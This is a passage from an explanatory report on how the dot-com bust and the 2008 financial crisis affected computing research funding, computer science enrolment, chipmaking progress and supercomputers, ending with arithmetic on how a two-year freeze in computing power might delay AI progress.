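Even so, the economist Kenneth Flamm told the same symposium that the newest plants, which made chips with features smaller than 0.2 micrometres, were running as close to full capacity as they could. Because such plants can make advanced chips in the largest quantities and at the lowest cost, companies keep them running and leave older ones idle. Chipmakers therefore had good reason to develop the next process generation even during a glut. Their research spending still fell by 10 percent in 2001, which suggests that lost revenue contributed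 more to the cut than a lack of demand for better chips.

Some joint research programmes planned to grow. Chip companies, equipment makers and DARPA gave a group of university research centres $22 million a year, which Scalise expected to reach $60 million within several years. Another industry programme spent $40 million a year on university research and supported more than 700 graduate students. The largest, International SEMATECH, spent $140 million a year on manufacturing technology. Together, these programmes were far too small to make up for a 10 percent cut across the industry.

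Scalise argued that the government should pay for more basic research because companies tend to cut R&D in downturns. What happened in 2001 fits his view better than his association's later claim that research spending holds steady. But he was too optimistic in expecting growth to return in the last quarter of 2001. American chip companies kept cutting capital expenditure until 2003.

### Students stayed away for years

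The effect on students lasted much longer than the recession. The table covers American departments that award doctorates in computer science. Its figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008), and the rounded numbers are calculated from the percentage falls that the association reports.

| | Earlier high | 2006–07 or autumn 2007 | Change |
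|---|---|---|---|
| New computer science majors | 15,958 (autumn 2000) | 7,915 | −50% |
| Students enrolled | about 56,000 (2001–02) | 28,675 | −49% |
| Bachelor's degrees in the year | about 14,000 (2003–04) | 8,021 | −43% |

The number of degrees peaked well after the crash because students who had chosen the subject during the boom were still finishing. The same delay meant that the number kept falling after interest had steadied. Total enrolment rose by 6.2 percent in 2007–08, its first increase in six years, according to Campus Technology's *Computer Science Sees Surge in Undergrads, Researchers Say* (2009), but the number of degrees fell by another 10 percent. Employers hiring graduates in 2008 were therefore still affected by choices students had made around 2004.

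The association thought the decline was foreseeable, given the downturn and slow job growth. But the number of computer science degrees had also nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1986, to more than 42,000 a year across all American colleges, and then fallen to around 25,000. That slump began while the economy was growing, so students can turn away from computer science without a recession.

The bust is an even weaker explanation for the loss of women. The Computing Research Association's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005) reports that interest among women entering college fell by 80 percent between 1998 and 2004. By 2004 it was 93 percent below its 1982 peak. The bust may have worsened the decline, but women's interest had already been falling for most of two decades.

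The drop in undergraduates did not immediately reduce the number of new researchers. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends from the 2007-2008 CRA Taulbee Survey* reports that the departments surveyed awarded 1,877 doctorates in the year to June 2008, 5.7 percent more than the year before. Many recipients had probably started their doctorates soon after the crash, when industry jobs were scarce. Smaller undergraduate classes could later reduce the supply of American doctoral students, although departments can also recruit from abroad.

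### Did the bust speed up later progress?

Some people think the bust helped the next generation of internet companies by leaving them cheap fibre-optic cable and experienced engineers. Cable stays in the ground when its owner goes bankrupt, and someone who buys it for a fraction of what it cost to build can charge less to carry data, which would make it cheaper to run a search engine or a video service. Lower running costs would help research only indirectly, by making the services more profitable or giving researchers more data.

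There is better evidence that people moved to where they could do useful work. Google and Microsoft hired researchers from AT&T, and in 2005 Yahoo was planning a research programme of about $100 million a year, which Kearns thought was roughly the size of AT&T Labs at its best. Within four years of the cuts, Yahoo had chosen Brachman, the founder of AT&T's machine-learning group, to run its new laboratory in New York.

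But these are the careers of a few unusually well-known scientists. If the bust had generally moved workers into better companies, jobs in the technology sector should have kept shifting quickly between companies. The Kauffman Foundation's *Declining Business Dynamism in the US High-Technology Sector* found that this movement increased until about 2002 and then fell sharply, faster than in the economy as a whole. The rate at which people started software companies also plummeted in the early 2000s. It later doubled, according to O'Brien, who studied new firms for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. The recovery in software means the bust may have had some benefit, but the decline across the sector makes a large benefit unlikely.

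The bust's effect on research depends on how the researchers' later work compares with what they would have done had they stayed at Bell Labs and AT&T. Shih and her colleague, who had solved problems together in the corridor, planned to continue their speech project by email after they left. Kearns argued that a company laboratory could build a large group in one field, whereas a university that hires one AI specialist is much less likely to hire another the next year. But he also thought AI as a whole was thriving by 2005, with its best people spread across many universities. They could train students there, which may have done more for the field in the long run than keeping 15 experts in one laboratory.

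Researchers also recover from a layoff more quickly when other employers want their skills. When Yahoo later cut research, Microsoft set up a laboratory in New York for many of those leaving, and machine-learning researchers could choose among companies, universities and government laboratories. AT&T's machine-learning group had broken up before that demand existed.

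## What did the 2008 financial crisis do to computing research?

American companies cut their research funding by about 5 percent in 2009, almost as much as in 2002, the worst year of the dot-com bust. The federal government raised research spending that year, partly through a stimulus package, so total research spending fell much less. University computing departments gained a good deal from the federal increase. The chip industry as a whole cut back, but a few companies with plenty of cash kept their projects going.

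### Other funders replaced half the loss

Total US research spending fell 0.6 percent before adjusting for inflation, from $403 billion in 2008 to $400 billion in 2009, according to *R&D*, a chapter of National Science Foundation statistics. The economy shrank by 2.5 percent over the same period. The table gives the first estimates, in billions of dollars.

| Who paid | 2008 | 2009 | Change after inflation |
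|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 258.6 | 247.4 | −5.4% |
| Federal government | 117.6 | 124.4 | +4.7% |
| Universities | 10.7 | 11.4 | +5.7% |
| State and local governments | 3.5 | 3.7 | +3.4% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 12.6 | 13.6 | +6.7% |
| Total | 403.0 | 400.5 | −1.7% |

In 2005 dollars, business funding fell by $12.8 billion, and all the other funders together added about half as much, $6.5 billion. But the new money did not pay for the same work, because about four fifths of companies' research is development, while three quarters of university research is basic. The mismatch may be smaller than these averages suggest, because nearly all the cuts that Mezzanotti and Simcoe traced were to basic and applied research.

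The stimulus explains only part of the federal increase in 2009. Federal agencies committed $10.1 billion of stimulus money to research and research facilities in the budget year that ended that September, and expected to commit another $9.1 billion the next year, according to Yamaner, a government statistician. Agencies commit money before it is spent, so a three-year grant awarded in August 2009 mostly pays salaries in 2010 through 2012. University research spending rose 5.8 percent in 2009 and 6.9 percent in 2010, according to SSTI's *U.S. R&D Spending Remained Steady Through Recession, With Help From ARRA*, so the stimulus was still supporting laboratories after the recession ended.

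### What computing got from the stimulus

The National Science Foundation (NSF) received $3.0 billion of stimulus money. It gave $235 million to its computing directorate and $80 million to the office that paid for shared supercomputers and networks, according to NSF's *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009*. Together, these made up about a tenth of NSF's stimulus money. Computing may also have received some of another $500 million for instruments and laboratories. Other agencies had stimulus money too, but NSF supplied about 82 percent of federal funding for basic computer science research at universities, according to the budget document *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*.

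The extra $235 million came on top of a regular budget of $574.5 million, giving the directorate 51 percent more than it had in 2008. The increase was very large for university researchers but small by industry standards. Intel alone spent 24 times the extra amount on research in 2009.

The directorate received 5,661 proposals that year and funded 1,735 of them, 379 with stimulus money:

- with the stimulus: 1,735 ÷ 5,661 = 31 percent funded
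- without those 379 awards: 1,356 ÷ 5,661 = 24 percent funded

The stimulus awards involved about 1,500 senior researchers, 2,300 graduate students and 120 postdoctoral researchers. NSF expected the success rate to drop back to 25 percent in 2010.

The money became available only in May 2009, seven months into the budget year. By then, many NSF programmes had turned down proposals that reviewers had rated "very good" to "excellent". NSF let the programmes reconsider these, and 318 of its 4,599 stimulus awards in all fields went to proposals it had rejected.

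A one-year increase in funding can also cause trouble later. About 40 percent of NSF awards last three years, so extra grants in 2009 would bring extra renewal applications in 2012, after the stimulus money was gone. NSF dealt with this partly by making the stimulus grants longer, averaging 2.9 years instead of about 2.5. It also used its regular budget to pay for more multi-year grants in full at the start, which left more money free in later budgets. Paying in advance uses up money faster, so without the stimulus the regular budget could probably have supported somewhat more than 24 percent of the computing proposals.

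### The Computing Innovation Fellows

American universities were about to award a record of some 1,800 doctorates in computing just as universities and company laboratories were cutting hiring. In February 2009, members of the Computing Community Consortium, part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), proposed paying for temporary research posts so that these graduates could stay in the field.

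The scheme started quickly. According to CRA's *CIFellows*, NSF received the proposal in March and approved it on 15 May, and applications closed on 9 June. By early July a committee had chosen 60 fellows from more than 500 applicants. Lee, Lazowska and Jones (2009) wrote in *The Computing Innovation Fellows Project* that NSF could not have acted in time on its own and relied on an outside organisation that researchers already trusted.

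Each applicant had to find a mentor at a different institution, which could be a company as long as the fellow was free to publish. No university could produce or host more than two of the first 60 fellows. The posts lasted one year and could be extended to two. Because the job market recovered slowly, NSF paid for 47 more fellows in 2010 and 20 in 2011, making 127 in all.

*First CIFellows sub-award completed!* (Lazowska, 2009) reports that the first award was worth $15 million. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a second award of just under $15.0 million and a third of $6.0 million. The three awards total about $36 million, or $284,000 per fellow, including second years and the cost of running the scheme. Some of this may overlap with the $235 million of stimulus, so adding the two amounts could count some money twice.

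CRA's evaluation centre later surveyed 66 fellows and 117 applicants who had found postdoc positions elsewhere. The groups had been equally interested in a permanent academic career when they finished their doctorates. Among those who had wanted one, the fellows were more likely to still want it after their postdoc, according to CRA's *Postdoc Experiences* (2014). Cundiff (2014), in *CIFellows Evaluation Report is Now Available*, reports that fellows were also happier with their postdocs and earned more, even after the evaluators allowed for differences in merit.

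These results suggest that the fellowships were good postdocs. They provide little evidence about whether the scheme kept people in research, because everyone in the comparison group had stayed in research for at least a while. In the first year, the committee picked about one in nine applicants, and the strongest applicants were probably the least likely to leave the field anyway. Of the first 60 fellows, 17 found other posts within a year, some of them permanent, according to CRA's *NSF Funds Second Cohort of Computing Innovation Fellows* (2010). The fellowship may have made them more attractive to employers, or they may have only needed to wait for the job market to improve. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, including those who left research.

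CRA nevertheless considered the scheme a success and revived it during the pandemic. Its 2020 proposal, in *CIFellows 2020 For the Record*, credits the original scheme with keeping 127 young scholars in research. That is an upper limit, since it assumes all of them would otherwise have left.

### Most governments did not copy the American response

The American increase fits the pattern that Pellens and colleagues found among the leading innovators in their 29 OECD countries. For each extra percentage point that a leading innovator's economy shrank, its public research spending grew about half a percentage point faster.

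The other countries generally did not cut their public research budgets, but they did not make up for companies' cuts either. Most OECD countries avoided cuts in 2009, though some in the European Union struggled to maintain their budgets over the next few years. Spain and Greece made severe cuts after 2008, while Germany greatly expanded its research programmes, especially for small and medium-sized companies.

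Pellens and colleagues warn that this pattern could widen the gap between strong and weak innovators. A weakness in their evidence is that they sorted countries by a ranking from 2020, after the period they studied. A country that protected spending on its laboratories in 2009 may have ranked higher in 2020 partly as a result.

They also found that over the whole business cycle, governments kept support for company research fairly steady, while funding for universities and government laboratories rose and fell with the economy. University computing research is therefore more vulnerable to public budget problems than national totals suggest.

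### Intel's $7 billion

Chip companies worldwide cut their research spending by 10 percent in 2009. Intel kept its research spending at $5.7 billion, although its revenue fell from $37.6 billion to $35.1 billion, according to Intel's *2009 Annual Report* (2010).

On 10 February 2009 Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, announced that the company would spend $7 billion over two years to make chips with its new 32-nanometre process, named after the nominal size of the smallest features on a chip. Intel's *2-Year Plan to Focus on Leading-Edge Technologies* (2009) called this the company's largest investment ever in a new manufacturing process. The money was for existing sites in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico, where it would support about 7,000 jobs.

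Intel's revenue fell by 23 percent in the last quarter of 2008, and its CEO, Paul Otellini, called the economy the worst he had seen in almost 35 years at the company. In *Intel CEO Paul Otellini Takes a Long Look Ahead* (2009), he explained why Intel was still going ahead with its new manufacturing process. He said customers replace a computer only when a better one is available, so Intel had to keep making its own products obsolete, and a rival would use the new technology if Intel did not. He also said that the process already worked, so the only real risk was weak demand, and that Intel could pay for everything from its $15 billion in cash.

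Few competitors could do the same. Otellini said a new factory of this kind cost about $4.5 billion and had to bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year to pay for itself, more than the revenue of most chip companies. He named only Samsung and TSMC as still investing on Intel's scale.

Three weeks before the announcement, Intel (2009) said it would close or stop production at five older plants in Malaysia, the Philippines, Oregon and California, affecting 5,000 to 6,000 employees, although some would move to other sites. Intel was moving its money from old technology to new, much as chipmakers in 2001 had kept their newest plants busy and left older ones idle.

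The $7 billion was also less of an increase than it sounded. It was mostly capital expenditure, not research, and it came to $3.5 billion a year. Intel's total spending on plant and equipment fell 13 percent, from $5.2 billion in 2008 to $4.5 billion in 2009, though the company protected its most advanced process.

Intel kept to the plan's schedule. By the end of 2009 it was making 32-nanometre chips in large numbers and had demonstrated the next generation, at 22 nanometres. Much of the research behind the 32-nanometre process must have come before the crash, since Intel showed a working processor on the day of the announcement.

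### Nvidia's graphics chips

Nvidia, which designed graphics chips for computer games, did much worse in the recession. Its financial year ends in late January, so the year to January 2009 nearly matches calendar 2008. The revenue and profit figures come from Nvidia's results for that year, Sramana Mitra, a company release on TechPowerUp, and the report Nvidia sent shareholders in 2011.

| Year to the end of January | Revenue | Profit or loss |
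|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $4.1 billion | $798 million profit |
| 2009 | $3.4 billion | $30 million loss |
| 2010 | $3.3 billion | $68 million loss |
| 2011 | $3.5 billion | $253 million profit |

In the quarter that ended in January 2009, Nvidia's revenue was 60 percent lower than a year earlier. The company froze most hiring, but it still had 435 more employees than the year before and $1.26 billion in cash and investments.

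Research continued through the losses. Nvidia spent $302 million on it in the three months to April 2009, or 45 percent of revenue, and $218 million in the same quarter a year later, according to its filing *Q1'11 Form 10Q*. The first figure probably includes a one-off charge for employees' stock options, so the real cut was likely smaller than the 28 percent these figures suggest. The charge would also inflate the 45 percent ratio, which was high partly because revenue had collapsed.

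One of the projects that Nvidia kept going was CUDA, software it had released in 2007 that let programmers use graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. A graphics chip has hundreds of small processors because it has to work out the colours of many points on a screen at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose that one layer of a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Each output depends on every input, so the layer needs a million multiplications:

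1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

None of these multiplications depends on another. A processor that does 4 at a time needs 250,000 rounds, while one that does 500 at a time needs 2,000. The real advantage is smaller, because each processor on a graphics chip is slower and moving data takes time. It can still cut training from months to days.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used CUDA and two Nvidia gaming cards to train a neural network that recognised objects in photographs. The network won a major competition with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Researchers who had ignored neural networks began using them, and many bought Nvidia's chips because the software for them already existed.

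During the slump Nvidia was also helping universities learn to use CUDA. Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009) reports that in November 2009 the company recognised a group at the University of Tennessee that was teaching CUDA. The group was also writing libraries for linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that includes these multiplications. Public money supported a little of the same work. ProPublica's list of stimulus spending includes a $99,736 grant to the University of Arkansas for research on large computing problems, using machines that could include graphics processors.

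### Does spending through a slump pay?

Executives and business writers like stories of this kind, but Intel and Nvidia are famous partly because they did well. Suppose that 100 companies keep spending through a slump and 100 cut back. Of the spenders, 5 become industry leaders and 40 go bankrupt. Of the companies that cut back, none becomes a leader and 20 go bankrupt. Anyone who studied only the five leaders would conclude that spending explained their success, even though the spenders were twice as likely to go bankrupt.

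The companies that failed are easy to forget. The German memory-chip maker Qimonda was developing a promising new design when it went bankrupt in January 2009. Intel's finance chief, Stacy Smith, said later that year that investing in downturns had worked well for Intel, but that many companies had gone bankrupt by doing so blindly.

Intel and Nvidia also had advantages unrelated to their decision to keep spending. Both entered the crisis with plenty of cash. Intel's one big risk, weak demand, soon faded, as worldwide shipments of PC processors rose by 6 percent in 2009. In 1982, by contrast, Intel had expanded in expectation of a recovery that did not last. The 32-nanometre process also did not give Intel a permanent lead, and by 2021 the company was spending heavily to catch up in manufacturing.

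Nvidia's success involved even more luck. It told shareholders in 2011 that it had begun its work on parallel processors about five years earlier because it expected energy use to limit large data centres. So it made the decision during a boom, and the largest reward came from neural networks, years after the recession. During the slump, Nvidia kept the project going, which is easier to justify than starting an expensive new one.

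Mezzanotti and Simcoe's study of debts that fell due in 2008 is better evidence, because they did not choose companies for their later success. The companies with these debts later produced fewer well-cited patents, which suggests that a company loses useful inventions when a cash shortage forces it to cut research. The study does not show that those inventions would have earned back their cost, or that a company should borrow heavily in a recession to do more research than usual.

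## Do economic shocks delay the most advanced technology?

New generations of chips kept arriving on time through the dot-com bust and the financial crisis, although chip companies cut their research by 10 percent in 2001 and again in 2009. The shocks slowed the spread of new technology more than its invention. The longest delays came from problems with the physics or disagreements about who should pay, and several occurred while the economy was growing.

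AI may be more exposed to economic shocks, because its developers have relied on a supply of computing power that grows several-fold each year. At the rates of progress researchers measured up to 2025, a two-year freeze in that supply would have delayed AI by roughly one to two years.

### Three kinds of delay

A shock can delay the first working example of a technology or the point at which most buyers have it. It can also set the technology back permanently, so that at every later date it is below the level it would otherwise have reached.

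Suppose that the fastest computer in the world doubles in speed every year, from 100 to 200, 400, 800 and so on. A crisis then stops all progress for one year, so the computer that should have reached 800 is still at 400. What happens next decides how much the crisis matters:

- If engineers kept designing during the pause, they may jump straight to 1,600 the next year, and the delay disappears.
- If speed goes back to doubling every year, every later record comes one year late.
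- If speed now grows by only 50 percent a year, it reaches 900 after two more years instead of 3,200. The delay is already almost two years and keeps growing.

Each kind of delay needs its own evidence. The best test of whether a shock delayed the first example of a technology is to compare its date with the plan engineers had before the shock. The age of the equipment in use and the performance of ordinary machines are useful for detecting delays in mass rollout, since a few rich buyers can keep setting records while everyone else waits. A shift to a lower path of progress is the hardest to show, because it takes many years of data and a reason to think the old trend would have continued without the shock.

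Because research takes years to reach a product, any damage from the 2008 crash should appear around 2012 to 2014.

### Chip generations kept a two-year rhythm

Charts in Hutcheson's *The R&D Crisis* (2005) give a date for each process generation in the chip industry from 1957 to 2005. Intel's dates for the last few of these generations match, and the table uses Intel's dates for later generations.

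| Process generation | Year of first production | Years since the last | US economy in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nanometres | 2001 | 2 | Dot-com bust |
| 90 nanometres | 2003 | 2 | Slow recovery |
| 65 nanometres | 2005 | 2 | Growth |
| 45 nanometres | 2007 | 2 | Growth |
| 32 nanometres | 2009 | 2 | Financial crisis |
| 22 nanometres | 2011 | 2 | Slow recovery |
| 14 nanometres | 2014 | 3 | Growth |
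| 10 nanometres | 2019 | 5 | Growth |

Neither slump interrupted the move to smaller features, and the 1970s look similar. By Hutcheson's dates, the industry went from 5-micrometre to 4-micrometre features between 1974 and 1976, despite the first oil shock. The next step took longer, from 1976 to 1979, even though those were boom years. The step from 1979 to 1982 also took three years, but the recessions of 1980–82 are a weak explanation because the previous step was just as slow.

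Intel blamed the delay to its 14-nanometre process on too many defective chips. Of its processes, this is the one that might show delayed damage from 2009, but Intel had kept its research budget steady through the crisis and raised it to more than $8 billion by 2011. Its 10-nanometre process came about three years later than planned because of similar problems with defects, while the company was making record profits.

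These dates mark only when the first factory started, so they would be the same even if every other chipmaker had fallen a generation behind.

Hutcheson worried about a different danger, that research was becoming unaffordable even without a recession. Chip sales were growing by about 6 percent a year and research spending by 12 percent. At those rates, research would take up 40 percent of revenue by 2020. He warned that if companies responded by slowing the pace of new generations, they would enter a "downward spiral" in which chips improved less, customers bought fewer of them, and even less money was left for research. This did not happen. In 2020 chip companies spent about 14.5 percent of their sales on research. That figure leaves out the equipment makers, but their spending is far too small to make up the difference.

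### Supercomputers after 2008

Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest publicly known supercomputers twice a year, by how quickly they solve a large set of equations. The table shows the combined speed of all 500 machines. One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

| June list | Combined speed, petaflops | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 | |
| 2009 | 23 | about 90% |
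| 2010 | 32 | about 40% |
| 2011 | 59 | about 80% |
| 2012 | 123 | about 110% |
| 2013 | 223 | about 80% |
| 2014 | 274 | about 25% |
| 2015 | 363 | about 30% |

Growth halved in the year to June 2010, when machines ordered during the crisis would have appeared. It then recovered, and in 2012 it was faster than before the crisis. This looks like a delay of about a year.

The very fastest supercomputers show no delay. The speed record rose from 1 petaflop in June 2008 to 10 petaflops in November 2011, about the same pace as in the decade before. Governments pay for most of these machines, and the American stimulus helped fund an upgrade to Jaguar, the Oak Ridge machine that became the world's fastest in November 2009.

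The slowest machine on the list did much worse. According to the list's organisers, its speed grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 but by only 55 percent a year from 2008 to 2014. Many of the machines near the bottom belong to companies, which had good reason to keep old computers running in 2009. But tight budgets don't fully explain the slowdown, because these machines did not catch up once the companies' budgets recovered.

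Physics is a better explanation for the slowdown in later years. Until the mid-2000s, a smaller transistor also used proportionally less power, so engineers could pack in more of them and run them faster without the chip overheating. Once that stopped being true, a faster supercomputer increasingly meant a larger electricity bill for every buyer, whatever the state of the economy. The first petaflop machine came 11 years after the first teraflop one, but the next thousandfold increase in speed took 14 years and arrived in 2022. American planners had once hoped to reach it by 2018.

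### Larger wafers

Chipmakers cut their chips from round slices of silicon called wafers. A wafer 300 millimetres across has more than twice the area of a 200-millimetre one:

(300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25

Many steps treat the whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer makes each chip cheaper. But to switch to larger wafers, a chipmaker has to replace nearly every machine in the factory, and the companies that make the machines have to develop them years before they can sell any.

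The industry originally planned to move to 300-millimetre wafers in the late 1990s but postponed the move when chip sales slumped in 1998. The German company Infineon began volume production in Dresden in December 2001, at the bottom of the next slump, and Intel followed in 2002. In this case, a shortage of money does seem to have delayed a working technology by about three years.

The equipment makers, who had paid for much of the development, then had to sell their new machines to customers with idle factories. By 2005, Hutcheson's charts showed equipment makers about to spend less on research than chipmakers for the first time in three decades. The equipment market was flat, and he judged that the equipment makers' returns had become too low to justify the spending.

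In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for pilot production on 450-millimetre wafers in 2012. Moving from 300 to 450 millimetres would have increased the wafer's area 2.25 times, as the move from 200 to 300 had. The equipment makers were reluctant, because only a handful of customers could afford such a factory and each would need fewer machines. ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print patterns on chips, paused its 450-millimetre work in late 2013. A joint programme in New York State wound down a few years later, and chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers.

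The project stopped for financial reasons, since no law of physics ruled it out. A recession was not the cause, because the companies announced the plan just before the crash and abandoned it during a recovery. At most, the slump of 2001 contributed indirectly, because equipment makers learned from it that they might not recover what they spent on a new wafer size.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

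Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned mask, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light used before it. Researchers in Japan and at Bell Labs made the first EUV images in the 1980s. Intel hoped to use EUV in factories by the mid-2000s, but volume production did not start until about 2018 at Samsung and 2019 at TSMC.

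Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light. After ten mirrors, this is what remains:

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or about 3 percent

The light source therefore has to be extremely bright. ASML's machines make the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser, 50,000 times a second. Chipmakers needed about 250 watts to print wafers at a reasonable speed, but in 2011 the sources produced about 10 watts. ASML did not reach 250 watts until 2017.

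EUV lithography was short of money once, when the US government stopped funding it in 1996, but the economy was booming at the time. Intel then organised a group of companies to put up $250 million. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 percent of ASML and promised it about €1.4 billion for research, but the light source still took another five years. More money earlier might have saved some time, but it is difficult to find a year in which a downturn held the technology back.

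### Does the whole economy fall behind?

A shock could do lasting damage even if it doesn't delay the most advanced technology, because new technology raises output only when companies use it. Diego Anzoategui, Diego Comin, Mark Gertler and Joseba Martinez make this argument in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (2019).

In one economic model, research creates new technologies, and companies then have to spend money and skilled labour to put them to use. Spending on both research and adoption falls in a recession. If there are 100 working technologies that companies do not yet use, they might adopt 20 in a normal year and 15 in a slump. After a three-year slump, companies would be using at least a dozen fewer technologies than they otherwise would have, even though no invention was delayed. Productivity would stay lower for years, until they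 had worked through the backlog.

The four economists fitted the model to US data and concluded that the recession itself caused a significant fraction of the fall in productivity after 2008. Slower adoption was the main cause. This fits the chip and supercomputer figures, in which ordinary users fell behind while the leaders did not.

Critics object that the crisis came too late to have caused the slowdown in productivity growth. John Fernald, an economist who compiles widely used productivity data, found that American productivity growth slowed several years before the crisis, most of all in industries that make or heavily use information technology. With Robert Hall, James Stock and Mark Watson, he argued in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009* (2017) that the weak productivity growth of those years was largely unrelated to the recession. On this view, the productivity gains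 from the computers and internet of the 1990s were running out.

Both explanations can be partly right, and they are hard to separate in the data. A model of this kind depends on an assumption about how fast productivity would have grown without the crisis. If growth was already slowing, some of the apparent damage from the recession would have happened anyway.

### A two-year freeze in AI computing power

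AI developers make progress by using more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of it. If computing power grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic progress makes it six times as effective, the combined effect is 4 × 6 = 24 times. Now suppose that a shock stops the growth in computing power for two years, while researchers go on improving their methods at the same rate:

- without the freeze: 24 × 24 = 576 times
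- with the freeze: 6 × 6 = 36 times

AI developers fall short by a factor of 16. At the normal rate of progress, a factor of 24 a year, they need about 0.9 years to make that up. If algorithmic progress also runs at half speed, it gains a factor of 6 over the two years instead of 36. The shortfall is then a factor of 96, which takes about 1.4 years to make up at the normal rate.

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes that growth returns to its old rate and that no one catches up by buying extra chips afterwards. In general, a freeze of T years costs

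T × (c + s × a) ÷ (c + a)

where c and a are the logarithms of the yearly growth in computing power and in algorithmic efficiency, and s is the share of algorithmic progress that the freeze takes away.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests. To separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms, the paper compared models that a company had trained in the same way but with different amounts of computing power. It had only three such families of models, all from Meta, and its estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from none to a fiftyfold gain a year. Using only the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central estimate to ninefold.

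Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, arrived at 3.5-fold by a different method. They also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. The table uses a 4.5-fold rate and shows the delay, in years, from a two-year freeze.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithms carry on as before | Half speed | Algorithms stop |
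|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, best algorithms) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |

Whether algorithmic progress continues during the freeze can change the answer by a year or more, while the choice among these three rates changes it by a few months. The rate would matter as much only at the extreme ends of the range that Ho and colleagues found. A fiftyfold rate, for example, lowers the first column to 0.6 years.

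The researchers' capability scale allows a rough check. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, and the researchers estimate that they would still gain about 0.3 a year with computing power fixed. Over two years, the models would gain 0.6 units instead of 1.1, and making up the missing 0.5 would again take 0.9 years. The estimates for fixed computing power range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the delay could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 years.

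### Do better algorithms need more computing power?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a freeze would also affect them. They disagree about how much.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress is limited only by computing power for experiments, and that new ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, steady progress requires more and more experiments. During a freeze, algorithmic progress would fade gradually rather than stop immediately, so the delay would approach the last column of the table only if the freeze were long.

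Their main result concerns slower growth in computing power, not a freeze. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At half that speed, a goal five doublings away takes 70 months instead of 35, and one ten doublings away takes 140 instead of 70. The delay grows with the difficulty of the goal, so a permanent slowdown can do far more harm than a temporary stop.

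If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the estimated arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Halving the growth of computing power reduces progress by 50 percent if computing power is the only input and by 45 percent if human researchers are also counted, so including them makes little difference.

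The more important assumption, that AI cannot speed up research by doing research itself, became harder to defend in 2026. The evaluation group METR reported in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably caused most of that acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same report that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

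If total progress has doubled and all of the increase comes from better algorithms, the same two-year freeze would cause a delay of only about half a year, because developers would make up the lost progress twice as fast. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and a laboratory that cannot get more chips can run fewer of these systems than it planned. Automation could therefore make research more dependent on computing power.

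The history of algorithms offers some evidence that computing power matters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review that found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and test, and that small experiments would not have revealed them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that many methods help more as training runs get larger, but he judges that this has little effect on AI-driven research. He thinks companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. A freeze would also leave laboratories with the chips they already had, so they could still find methods that work at the current scale, but not those that help only at a larger one.

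In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that three successive Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same score at this stage. Because of later training, overall capability still rose from 130 for the first model to 140.5 for the third on Anthropic's index.

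Kaplan also wrote that algorithms have dominated recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, less than outsiders had assumed. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest models may be exceptions. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ calculations in any single training run. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training use so much of it.

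Together, these claims suggest that the simple calculation misidentifies the main source of harm, which could be fewer experiments rather than smaller final training runs.

A company could also hide the damage for a while, setting new records on schedule while cutting the research needed for later ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that laboratories could keep enlarging their training runs about fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips away from experiments, even if their total computing power grew more slowly.

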